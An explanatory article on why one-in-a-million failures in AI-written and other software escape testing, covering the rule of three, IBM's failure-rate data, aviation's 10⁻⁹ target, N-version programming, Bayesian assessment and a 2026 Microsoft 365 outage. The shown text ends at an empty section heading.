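# Rare Errors in AI-Generated Code: Why One-in-a-Million Failures Go Unnoticed and What Sampling Can Catch

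## What a one-in-a-million failure is, and what seeing none proves

A software failure is rare when it occurs in only a tiny fraction of a program's runs. Rare failures matter more now because AI systems write a large and growing part of new code, and because that software may run millions or billions of times a day. Before releasing a change, developers usually run a test suite, a fixed set of perhaps hundreds or thousands of trial runs. A failure that occurs once in a million runs will almost certainly not appear in those tests, but it will occur about a thousand times a day in a service with a billion daily runs.

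Much of the new code comes from AI coding agents, which are programs built around a language model that read a codebase, edit its files, run its tests and submit the result. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for traces of these agents. In data through April 2026, they found over 320,000 commits (recorded sets of edits) a month that bore an agent's mark. The real number is higher, because many agents work under the name of the developer who runs them and leave no mark. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, often does leave one, but a search for its official account found only 28,154 of the 850,157 commits that a broader search found.

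### A defect that one input in a million sets off

Login systems often send the user a six-digit code and ask for it back. The Python function below decides whether to accept what the user typed.

```python
def accept(issued, typed):
    # issued: the code sent to this user, as a number,
    #         or None if the system has sent no code
    if not issued:
        return False
    return typed == issued
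```

The line `if not issued` should reject anyone the system hasn't sent a code. But Python treats the number zero as false, just as it treats `None`, so the function also rejects a user whose code is 000000, even when they type it correctly. Codes run from 000000 to 999999. If the system picks them uniformly at random, one in a million logins with a correctly typed code will fail on average. Writing `if issued is None` instead fixes the bug.

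The faulty line is a *defect*, a mistake in the code that is present whether or not it ever causes harm. The refused login is a *failure*, a single run or output that goes wrong. A defect's *trigger rate* is the probability that one run in real use sets it off, which here is 10⁻⁶.

The mix of inputs, loads and machines that software encounters in real use is called its *operational profile*. The trigger rate depends on this profile as much as on the code. If the same function moves to a company whose codes start at 100000, the trigger rate drops to zero, but the defect is still there. If someone rewrites the code generator to fall back on zero whenever its source of random numbers is unavailable, every login might fail during an outage of that source, even though `accept` hasn't changed.

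Testing also requires a way to decide whether an output is right, which software testers call an *oracle*. It can be a reference program, a written specification or a human reviewer. For `accept`, a one-sentence specification is enough: return true exactly when the system has sent a code and the user has typed that code. Without it, the failure is hard to notice because the function does not crash or write an error message. It returns `False`, as it correctly does for every mistyped code. The user asks for a new code, gets in on the second attempt and probably tells nobody.

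### Per change, per run, per request

People use "one in a million" for at least three different rates, and the unit often goes missing on the way.

| Rate | What counts as one trial | What one in a million would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per generated change | One change to a codebase, written by an AI system | Of a million such changes, one contains a mistake |
| Failures per run | One execution of the finished software | Of a million executions, one goes wrong |
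| Failures per request | One prompt to a model, with its answer | Of a million answers, one is wrong |

An agent may send a model dozens of requests while making one change, and many requests produce no code. Failures per request and defects per change are therefore different quantities, even for the same model.

Suppose a model asked to write the login check makes the `if not issued` mistake in one answer out of a hundred. If a hundred companies each ask once and ship the answer they get, on average one of them ends up with the defect. One correct login in a million fails at that company, and none fails at the other ninety-nine. If all hundred companies have equal traffic, the overall failure rate is one in a hundred million correct logins. All three rates are accurate for the same mistake, so a rate given without its unit tells the reader very little.

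### How often AI-written changes need repair

AI-written code introduces far more than one defect per million changes. The most direct evidence comes from *Who Finishes the Job?*, in which Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tracked accepted pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a shared codebase. Of the 4,505 pull requests with a full 30 days of later history, 22.9% were followed within that time by a fix that touched at least one of the same files. Most of those fixes concerned something else. The researchers used a language model, which they checked against human annotators, to compare each agent's change with the later fix. By the model's judgment, 4.5% of the pull requests had introduced a problem that the later fix repaired. Correcting for the model's false alarms lowers the figure to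 4.1%, or about 41,000 changes in a million.

That figure counts repairs, and the rate of defects is probably higher. A mistake is counted only if somebody notices it and fixes it within a month. Half of the fixes came in the first week, as one would expect of mistakes that are easy to notice. The count would almost certainly have missed the login defect, because a site with 10,000 logins a month would issue the code 000000 only about once in eight years.

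The pull requests in this sample date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are much stronger, but the rate would have to fall by a factor of about 40,000 to reach one in a million. Somewhat newer data shows no sign of so large a drop. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Within 180 days of merging, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents, compared with 2.7% of those written by people. These are percentages of lines, so they can't be converted into defects per change, and a bug fix often changes correct lines next to the faulty one.

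The evidence conflicts on whether agents make more mistakes than people. Over the period for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had data on both groups, 3.68% of agent pull requests needed a verified fix, against 2.34% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that agents introduced bugs at rates similar to or lower than those of people, though most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The study compared 2,275 accepted agent pull requests with as many human ones from Python projects, tracing bug fixes back to the commits that had introduced the faulty code. Its method is coarser, since it counts any commit whose message contains a word such as "fix" or "broken" as a bug fix, whereas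 Takerngsaksiri and colleagues judged each repair against the change it was supposed to repair.

Other measures also give mixed results. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of 23,333 agent patches and 7.40% of 36,991 human patches. These are edits that may break other code that relies on what they changed, though they may be deliberate and may break nothing in practice. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on AI-written and human-written files from the same repositories. CodeQL inspects code without executing it and raises alerts about suspected problems, which someone still has to confirm. It raised 12.81 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 11.58 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of error-level alerts were nearly equal, at 0.840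 for AI code and 0.846 for human code, but high-severity security alerts were twice as frequent in AI code, at 0.934 against 0.464.

Agents and people may well be given different kinds of work, which could explain part of the disagreement. But the disputed rates differ by a factor of only about two, while all of these repair rates, for people and AI alike, are tens of thousands of times higher than one in a million. So when someone calls an error in AI-written code one in a million, they usually mean a trigger rate, as with the login check, or the rate of one narrow kind of error. A model might compare two passwords in a particular insecure way once in a million answers while making all its other mistakes far more often.

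### What a clean test record proves

Let *p* be the probability that a single run fails, and suppose that testers make *n* independent runs. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. The chance of seeing at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the login check *p* is 10⁻⁶, and the formula gives the following chances.

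| Runs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A suite of a thousand random tests would miss this defect 999 times out of 1,000. A million runs (the middle row) would produce one failure on average, but some batches of that size would have two or three, and 37% would have none.

Testers face the problem from the other end. They do not know *p*; they know that they made *n* runs and saw nothing go wrong. What can they conclude? Certainly not that *p* is zero. They can, however, rule out large values of *p*, because with a large *p* a clean record would have been too great a stroke of luck. The usual convention sets the limit of tolerable luck at 5%. The highest rate still compatible with the record is then the value of *p* at which *n* clean runs have exactly a 5% chance:

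(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms on both sides turns this into *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if *n* independent trials show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The approximation is good once *n* exceeds 30 or so. For a thousand clean runs, the exact bound is 0.299%, and the rule gives 0.3%. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.61, so establishing the same bound takes about 1.5 times as many trials.

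A thousand clean tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to three in a thousand, which is three thousand times the true rate of the login defect. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. If the test plan allows one failure, the same bound takes about 4.7 million runs, and if it allows two, it takes 6.3 million.

The rule works for any kind of trial, including a change to a codebase. To show that fewer than one in a million AI-written changes contain a defect, someone would have to examine about three million of them and find no defects. At the monthly volume Khosravani and Mockus counted, it would take more than nine months for all the agent commits in their census to reach that number.

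The "95%" describes the test procedure, meaning that if the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would find no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*. That claim would require an assumption about how likely each rate was before testing. Under the simplest assumption, that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the two interpretations happen to give almost the same bound.

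Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession uses the same starting assumption to estimate the chance that the next run fails, which is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean runs. After a thousand clean runs of the login check, the estimate would be about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. It comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, since there were no failures to count.

Measuring a failure rate, rather than just putting an upper bound on it, requires seeing many failures. If each run fails with a small probability *p*, the number of failures in *n* runs averages *np*, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(*np*). Reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs at a rate of one in a million. That 10% is only one standard deviation. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% requires about 384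 failures, or 384 million runs.

A service with a billion runs a day handles about 11,600 every second. At *p* = 10⁻⁶, it produces a failure roughly every minute and a half, or around 1,000 a day. The three million test runs that lowered the bound to one in a million equal less than four and a half minutes of its traffic, and that bound still allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developers would need three billion clean trials.

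### What every such bound takes for granted

All of this arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the operational profile, and that the oracle recognises a failure when one occurs.

Multiplying the probabilities assumed that the runs were independent. The simplest way to break that assumption is to repeat inputs. Given the same input, `accept` always returns the same answer, so a campaign that tries 3,000 randomly chosen codes 1,000 times each produces three million clean runs but only as much evidence as 3,000. The bound is then one in a thousand. Partial dependence also weakens the evidence. Test inputs often come in families, such as a thousand variations on one recorded session, and members of a family tend to pass or fail together. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of runs, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and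 ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 1,000 and a correlation of just 0.01, three million runs count as about 273,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 91,000.

Dependence between tests occasionally helps. A tester who tries each of the million six-digit codes once is certain to hit 000000, whereas a million independent random draws miss it 37% of the time. Most programs have too many possible inputs for this. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

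The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose a programmer generates each test code by picking a random number between 100000 and 999999, a natural way to get six digits. Three million runs come out clean, but so would three billion, because the one code that triggers the failure begins with a zero and is never tested. The resulting bound applies only to codes that don't begin with a zero. The profile of real use includes loads and machines as well as inputs, so clean tests on machines unlike those in service support no bound on failures in service. The profile can also change. If new customers bring new inputs, the count of relevant clean trials starts again from close to zero.

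Testers most easily forget the assumption that the oracle detects every failure, because a missed failure looks exactly like a success. Many automated test runs check only that the program does not crash, and `accept` would pass that check on every run. If an oracle detects only a fraction *s* of failures, *n* clean trials bound *s* × *p*, so the bound on *p* itself is 3/(*sn*). An oracle that detects half of all failures therefore doubles the number of trials required, and one that detects none gives no bound. This is a particular danger when the same model writes both a function and its tests, because any misreading of what the function should do may also appear in the tests' expected answers.

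The test record contains *n* runs and no failures whether or not these assumptions hold, so anyone relying on the bound has to find out how the runs were produced.

### Running the code and reading it

Running a program exposes a defect only when the input triggers it. Each run of `accept` on a random input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the mistake, so a tester needs about 693,000 runs for a 50% chance of catching it. If the codes had twelve digits instead of six, the chance per run would be one in a trillion, and the tester would need about 693 billion runs.

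How rarely a bug is triggered doesn't affect how easy it is to find by reading the code. A programmer who remembers that Python treats zero as false can spot the mistake in `if not issued` in a few seconds, and the line looks the same whether the codes have six digits or twelve. Finding a mistake this way depends on how visible it is in the text and how good the reader is, and reviewers of every kind miss some mistakes. Running the code is far better for catching some other defects. When the mistake lies in how two distant files fit together, each file may look fine to a reader even though the program fails the first time it runs.

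Finding a particular error and bounding the failure rate are separate aims, and a method that does well at one may do nothing for the other. A tester who has been caught by this trap before will write a test in which the code is zero, and that test will fail at once. But the tester chose that input because it seemed likely to cause trouble, not at random from the operational profile, so the test can't help bound the failure rate in use. Even a hundred such tests without a failure wouldn't justify an upper limit of 3/100. Three million random runs without a failure do limit the failure rate of `accept`, but they leave the defect in place and give no indication of which line to look at.

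Someone who reads a batch of changes can count the defects per change, but reading alone also doesn't show how many failures per run those defects will cause. The line `if not issued` might lock out one user in a million, nobody, or at times everybody, and the reader has to find out how the system issues its codes to know which.

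## What IBM's failure records and aviation's safety target showed

To measure a defect's trigger rate in real software, researchers need to know how many times it has caused a failure and how long customers have run the program. Jones (2020) noted in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most fault data includes no measure of use. A 1984 study of IBM software is one of the few exceptions, because IBM charged customers by machine usage and so had the figures.

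Edward Adams published that study as *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*. Cobb and Mills (1990) report in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* that Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. Human programmers wrote all of this software. When one customer ran into a defect, IBM wrote a fix and offered it to everyone. The study concerned whether the other customers should install it before the defect caused them trouble.

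### Most of the defects cause few of the failures

Cobb and Mills reproduce Adams's data with the defects sorted by mean time to failure, the average time one machine would run before a given defect caused a failure. The shares below are averages over the nine products.

| Mean time to failure (years of use) | Share of defects | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
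| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the defects were so rare that each would cause a failure on a single machine only once every 5,000 years, on average. Together with the 1,580-year class, they made up 61.6% of the defects and caused 2.9% of the failures. The two classes whose defects caused failures most often made up 1.4% of the defects and caused 53.7% of the failures. The last column is each class's share of defects divided by its mean time to failure, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%.

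The nine products had very different purposes, but the pattern hardly varied between them. The 5,000-year class held between 31.2% and 34.3% of the defects in every product.

A defect that causes an average of one failure per 5,000 years of running time will cause about one failure a year among 5,000 machines running the same program. Adams treated failures as random events in running time, with a different rate for each defect, and estimated the spread of rates from the reports. The sizes of the classes therefore depend partly on the model. The reports covered only defects that had already caused trouble for at least one customer, so there were presumably even rarer ones that nobody had encountered yet.

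Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance comes from a small number of high-rate defects, which customers discover early in a program's life. Once the code had some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to install a fix for most newly found defects only if the problem appeared.

A fix for a 5,000-year defect spares a machine one failure every 5,000 years. But somebody has to prepare, distribute and install the fix, and it may contain a mistake of its own. If one such fix in a hundred introduced a new defect with a mean time to failure of 50 years, the new defects would cause as many failures as the fixes prevented. Cobb and Mills credit Adams with finding that most failures originated in an attempt to fix another failure, but Adams, in summarizing the work, said only that fixes can cause additional problems.

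This advice does not apply to security flaws. An attacker who knows which input triggers a flaw can supply that input at will, so the rate at which ordinary users would trigger the flaw by accident does not indicate how dangerous it is.

### How long a defect survives testing

Cobb and Mills used the same table to argue for tests drawn at random from the operational profile over tests designed to run every path through the code. Path-by-path tests are as likely to hit a rare defect as a frequent one, so Cobb and Mills reckoned that 61.6% of the effort would go into fixes that remove 2.9% of the failures. They calculated that the next fix found by profile-based testing improves the mean time to failure more than twenty times as much as the next fix found by path-by-path testing. They were promoting a development method built around profile-based tests, but the table supports their basic point.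 It also means that the tests that improve reliability fastest are poor at finding rare defects.

How poor they are depends on the trigger rate and the length of the test. For software that runs continuously, it is easier to count hours than runs, so let *r* be a defect's trigger rate per hour. The defect causes no failure in *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−*rt*), the continuous counterpart of the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* clean runs. Suppose that developers repair every defect the first time it causes a failure. The defect is then still present after *t* hours with probability e^(−*rt*), and if it is present it causes *r* failures an hour. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is

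*r* × e^(−*rt*)

For a test of 10,000 hours, this gives the following values.

| Mean time to failure of the defect | Chance that it survives the test | Expected failures per hour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.0045% | 0.000000045 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 0.000037 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 0.0000090 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 0.00000099 |
| 5,000 years | 99.98% | 0.000000023 |

Frequent defects contribute little because developers have almost certainly found them. Very rare ones almost always survive, but each does little harm. The contribution is largest in between. Setting the derivative of *r* × e^(−*rt*) to zero gives *r* = 1/*t*, so the worst possible defect has a mean time to failure equal to the length of the test. Its contribution is 1/(e·*t*), where e is about 2.718, and no defect can exceed that. If the program started with *N* defects, the expected failure rate after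 testing is at most

*N*/(e·*t*)

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) published this bound in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. For 100 defects and 10,000 hours of testing, which is more than a year of continuous running, the bound is 100/27,183, or about 0.0037 failures an hour. That is one failure every 272 hours.

The formula limits an average rather than giving a 95% upper bound, so a particular program may turn out worse. Unlike the rule of three, it doesn't require a test without failures, but it does require a value for *N*, which is usually estimated from the size of the program. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield start from such an estimate and extend the bound to the worst-case probability that a program survives a given period.

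Real defects are rarely all of the worst kind. If the 100 defects had the spread in Adams's table, the failure rate after 10,000 hours of testing would be about 0.000075 an hour, roughly a fiftieth of the bound. Testing itself would have lowered the rate by only 22%, exposing on average fewer than one of the 100 defects. After a million hours, the expected rate would be about 0.000011 an hour, almost a third of the bound for a test of that length, and nearly all of the 5,000-year defects would remain.

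The bound also assumes perfect repair. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) lists the conditions: developers detect and correct a defect as soon as it causes a failure, removing it does not change the failure rates of the others, and the operational profile stays the same. Adams warned that fixes can cause new problems, which conflicts with the assumption of perfect repair. Every bad fix adds to *N*, and the new defect has been through less testing than the old ones. Failures that the oracle misses weaken this bound just as they weaken the rule of three.

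The 2003 paper also suggests why so many defects are rare. A program is full of branches, points where it does one thing or another depending on its data. Code behind several branches runs only if each one goes the right way, so its chance of running is the product of the probabilities at each branch. Bishop and Bloomfield simulated this with branch probabilities picked at random between 0 and 1. Under that rule, a typical piece of code behind twenty branches would run about three times in a billion. Products of many random factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Another researcher, Mullen, had earlier found that this distribution fits the IBM data better than the power law that Adams used.

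They checked the idea on a program of more than 10,000 lines that human programmers had written for the European Space Agency. The code containing 28 of its recorded defects seemed to run about as often as the rest of the program, although 28 is too few to rule out a moderate difference. Their oracle was the same program with the known defects removed. It crashed in about 1% of the test cases for reasons they could not identify, and they excluded those cases.

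If the failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, the bound becomes *N*/(√(2π)·σ·*t*), where σ measures how widely the rates vary. For the IBM products, σ was between about 2.6 and 3.5. With σ set to 3, the bound in the example of 100 defects falls from 0.0037 to 0.0013 failures an hour. The explanation depends on how programs branch, so it should also apply to AI-written code, as long as the mistakes are not concentrated in the parts that run most often.

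### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The usual target for an aircraft's most critical functions is much lower, at about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that such requirements led them to ask whether anyone could show that software met a target that low.

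By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand. If the program fails during testing and the developers repair it, the count starts again because the repaired program is a new one.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that standard statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing for life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which were supposed to shorten the work, could not remove the need for excessive testing either. Testers using such a model record the time between failures as developers repair one defect after another, then fit a curve to the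 lengthening intervals and extrapolate.

Under the bound *N*/(e·*t*), guaranteeing an expected rate of 10⁻⁹ through testing and repair takes 368 million hours, or about 42,000 years, even if the program contains just one defect. Extrapolating a curve might give a better result, but the curve describes defects that have already caused failures, while the result at 10⁻⁹ depends on defects that have not yet caused any.

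Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that the reliability required of the most critical software is often at or beyond the limits of the field, more often because nobody can demonstrate it than because nobody can achieve it. A flight-control program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but a program a thousand times worse would probably also complete any test of realistic length without a failure.

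A Bayesian calculation, which combines a prior judgment with the test record, gives little assurance if its prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, as Laplace's rule does. After *t* hours without a failure, the program's chance of surviving another *s* hours is then *t*/(*t* + *s*). When *s* = *t*, that chance is one half, so a year of testing without a failure supports only even odds of a second year without one.

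Regulators have long known about the gap. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on flight-critical digital electronics, but *Design for Validation* cites the authority's Brian Perry as admitting that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The paper proposes designing systems so that their reliability does not directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

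Written standards are cautious too. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as code structure or the rate at which developers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Under its guidance for software already in service, nearly 500,000 failure-free operating hours support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours at 99% confidence, a failure rate ten thousand times aviation's target.

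### Why separately written versions do not solve the problem

Engineers guard against broken hardware by installing spares, but identical copies of a program don't protect against a defect in it, because every copy fails on the same input. N-version programming tries to avoid this problem by having separate teams write versions from the same specification. All the versions run together, and the system acts on the majority answer.

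If three versions failed independently, each in one hour out of 100,000, the probability that two particular versions would fail in the same hour would be 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. There are three pairs, so the majority would fail at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the target. Testers could establish the 10⁻⁵ rate for each version with 300,000 hours without a failure, which is a realistic amount of testing.

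But independence has to hold almost perfectly. If one version shares just 1% of its failures with another, the two fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target. Checking that the overlap is small enough means detecting joint failures at around 10⁻⁹ per hour, which again takes billions of hours of testing. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They held that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

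John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already shown in 1986 that the assumption of independence can fail. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson tested them all on a million randomly generated inputs. The versions were individually quite reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence could explain, because programmers working separately had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Eight versions failed at once on two of those inputs.

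AI-written versions behave much the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 accepted programs written by coding agents. There were 429 coincident failures, while the independence model predicted about 115. Strong similarities persisted even between programs from different agents and in different programming languages, so switching agents or languages is not enough to make the failures independent. Several AI reviewers checking one change may likewise miss the same errors.

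The researchers repeatedly traced the shared mistakes to a small set of weaknesses in the specification. When several versions fail on the same input during development, a team could therefore check the specification for the cause. Majority voting also significantly reduced the average number of failures. So redundancy can improve a system and help find particular errors, but multiplying the versions' failure rates doesn't give a valid failure rate for the whole system.

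### Adding evidence from before the test

So far the calculations have used almost nothing except the test record. Assessors usually know more, and this may include how the developers worked, how simple the program is and how similar programs have fared. Littlewood, Bishop, Bloomfield and others later developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to use such knowledge without overstating what it shows. The assessor commits to one modest prior belief and assumes the worst about everything that belief leaves open.

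Suppose that before any testing, an assessor assigns probability θ to the program having no defect that could cause a catastrophic failure. The assessor has no opinion on how the remaining probability, 1 − θ, is divided among the possible failure rates. The aim is to show that the failure rate is at most some limit *b*. The worst case puts all of the remaining probability on rates barely above *b*, because a program with a much higher rate would be less likely to pass a long test and so easier to rule out.

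A program with no such defect survives *t* hours with certainty. One with a rate just above *b* survives with probability e^(−*bt*). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rate exceeds *b* after *t* clean hours is therefore at most

(1 − θ)e^(−*bt*) / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−*bt*))

If θ is 90% and *b* is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expression falls to 5% when e^(−*bt*) = 9/19, after about 747 million hours without a failure. That is about a quarter of the hours required under the rule of three, but still far more than a test laboratory could run. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 50 years.

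The answer depends heavily on θ.

| Prior probability that the program has no such defect | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3 billion |
| 50% | 2.9 billion |
| 80% | 1.6 billion |
| 90% | 747 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost as many hours as the rule of three requires, and a more sceptical one needs even more. At 95% the prior belief already amounts to the whole claim. Starting at 95% rather than 90% therefore removes the need for 747 million hours of flight, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify one figure over the other. A track record of similar programs would help only if somebody knew how many of them were free of such defects, which is just as hard to establish.

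The requirement looks milder if the target applies to the expected failure rate, averaged over the rates the program might have. With θ at 90%, the worst-case average after *t* clean hours is about 0.039/*t*, slightly more than a tenth of 1/(e·*t*), the most that a single defect could contribute if it were certain to exist. The average falls to 10⁻⁹ after 39 million hours, which the same fleet would fly in less than three years. Even then, the chance that the program's actual rate is above the target could be nearly 10%.

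The prior belief also has to be stronger than the claim it supports. Suppose the assessor's only prior belief is 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹. In the worst case, the good programs fail at exactly that rate and the bad ones at a rate barely above it. Both kinds survive testing equally often, so the assessor's confidence stays at 90% however many hours the fleet flies without a failure.

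## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, failed for most of its users on 12 November 2026. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reported that Microsoft had ruled out AI as the cause, so this was a failure of ordinary software. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. The defect that caused it had passed load tests and then run worldwide for more than three months without visible harm.

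### How a fix brought down the gateway

Connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft services pass through a set of servers called the network gateway. In July, Microsoft began installing a Windows fix written only for these servers, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The fix contained a new defect, the danger Adams had warned of in 1984.

A server handles many requests at once by dividing the work among threads, and each processor core runs one thread at a time. When two threads need the same data, a lock makes one wait until the other has finished. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July update made threads compete for a lock inside an internal Windows process. Under heavy load, this contention exhausted the server's processing power and memory. The contention was worse on newer machines,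 which have more cores.

Some invented figures show why more cores can make a server more fragile. Suppose each request holds the lock for 20 millionths of a second. The server can then handle at most 50,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. If each core can process 2,000 requests a second, a server with 16 cores runs out of processing power at 32,000, when the lock is still free about a third of the time. A server with 64 cores has enough power for 128,000, so it reaches the lock's limit first. At 51,000 requests a second, the queue for the lock grows by 60,000 requests a minute. Every waiting request takes up memory, and threads that keep checking whether the lock is free waste processor time.

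Microsoft's load tests had focused on less powerful machines with fewer cores. On the 16-core server in the example, testers could raise the load to the machine's full capacity without the lock reaching its limit, so a longer test wouldn't have helped. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports, from a statement by the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, that the simulated traffic also differed from the real mix. The tests therefore departed from the operational profile in both machines and inputs, and a clean result could not bound the failure rate of the servers that later failed.

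About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched from another gateway to the one that carries Exchange Online. Part of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. In its preliminary report of 15 November, Microsoft put the loss at nearly 14% and blamed an unrelated problem from the day before. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Then North American traffic reached its peak. According to the final report, the three conditions together were within the normal operating range and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

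As servers stopped responding, automatic systems redirected their traffic to working servers, which then locked up too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. With 80% down and total traffic unchanged, each remaining server would face five times its previous load. Office Watch reports that the barriers meant to contain a failure within one region also did not work.

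Automated health checks can't always distinguish a failed server from a slow one, according to Panayot Kalinov, a software developer quoted in *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Rerouting is the right response to a failed server, but taking a slow one out of use pushes its load onto others that may be close to their own limit. Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint recovered earlier because they could move to other infrastructure, whereas Exchange Online was too large to switch.

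### Three ordinary conditions on one day

Suppose a fleet consists of the 64-core servers described above, each able to handle 50,000 requests a second before the lock gives out. On an ordinary day, each server receives 36,000 requests a second in its busiest hour. One day in five is a peak day, when it receives 40,000. On one day in ten, 14% of the servers are out of service, so each remaining server receives about 16% more traffic. On one day in fifteen, another service moves its traffic to this fleet, which adds 10%.

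If the three conditions occur independently, 750 days will on average divide up like this:

| Conditions on the day | Days out of 750 | Requests per second on each server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 504 | 36,000 |
| Peak only | 126 | 40,000 |
| Reduced capacity only | 56 | 41,900 |
| Shifted traffic only | 36 | 39,600 |
| Peak and reduced capacity | 14 | 46,500 |
| Peak and shifted traffic | 9 | 44,000 |
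| Reduced capacity and shifted traffic | 4 | 46,000 |
| All three | 1 | 51,200 |

Operators of this fleet would see each condition many times a year and come to consider it harmless. They would also see two conditions coincide, which would still leave spare capacity of at least 3,500 requests a second. The load exceeds the limit only when all three coincide, which happens on one day in 750, or about once in two years. The chance of no such day in the first 100 days is (749/750)¹⁰⁰, or about 88%. The operators would have to wait about six years to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

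The multiplication behind the last row (1/5 × 1/10 × 1/15) assumes the three conditions are independent, but real conditions often share causes. If whatever takes servers out of service also tends to make other services move their traffic onto the fleet, that shift might happen on one in three days with reduced capacity. All three conditions would then coincide once in 150 days, or about every five months. Operators can also make the coincidence rarer, perhaps much rarer, by postponing maintenance whenever another service has moved its traffic onto the fleet, but the defect would still be in the code.

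### What three clean months could show

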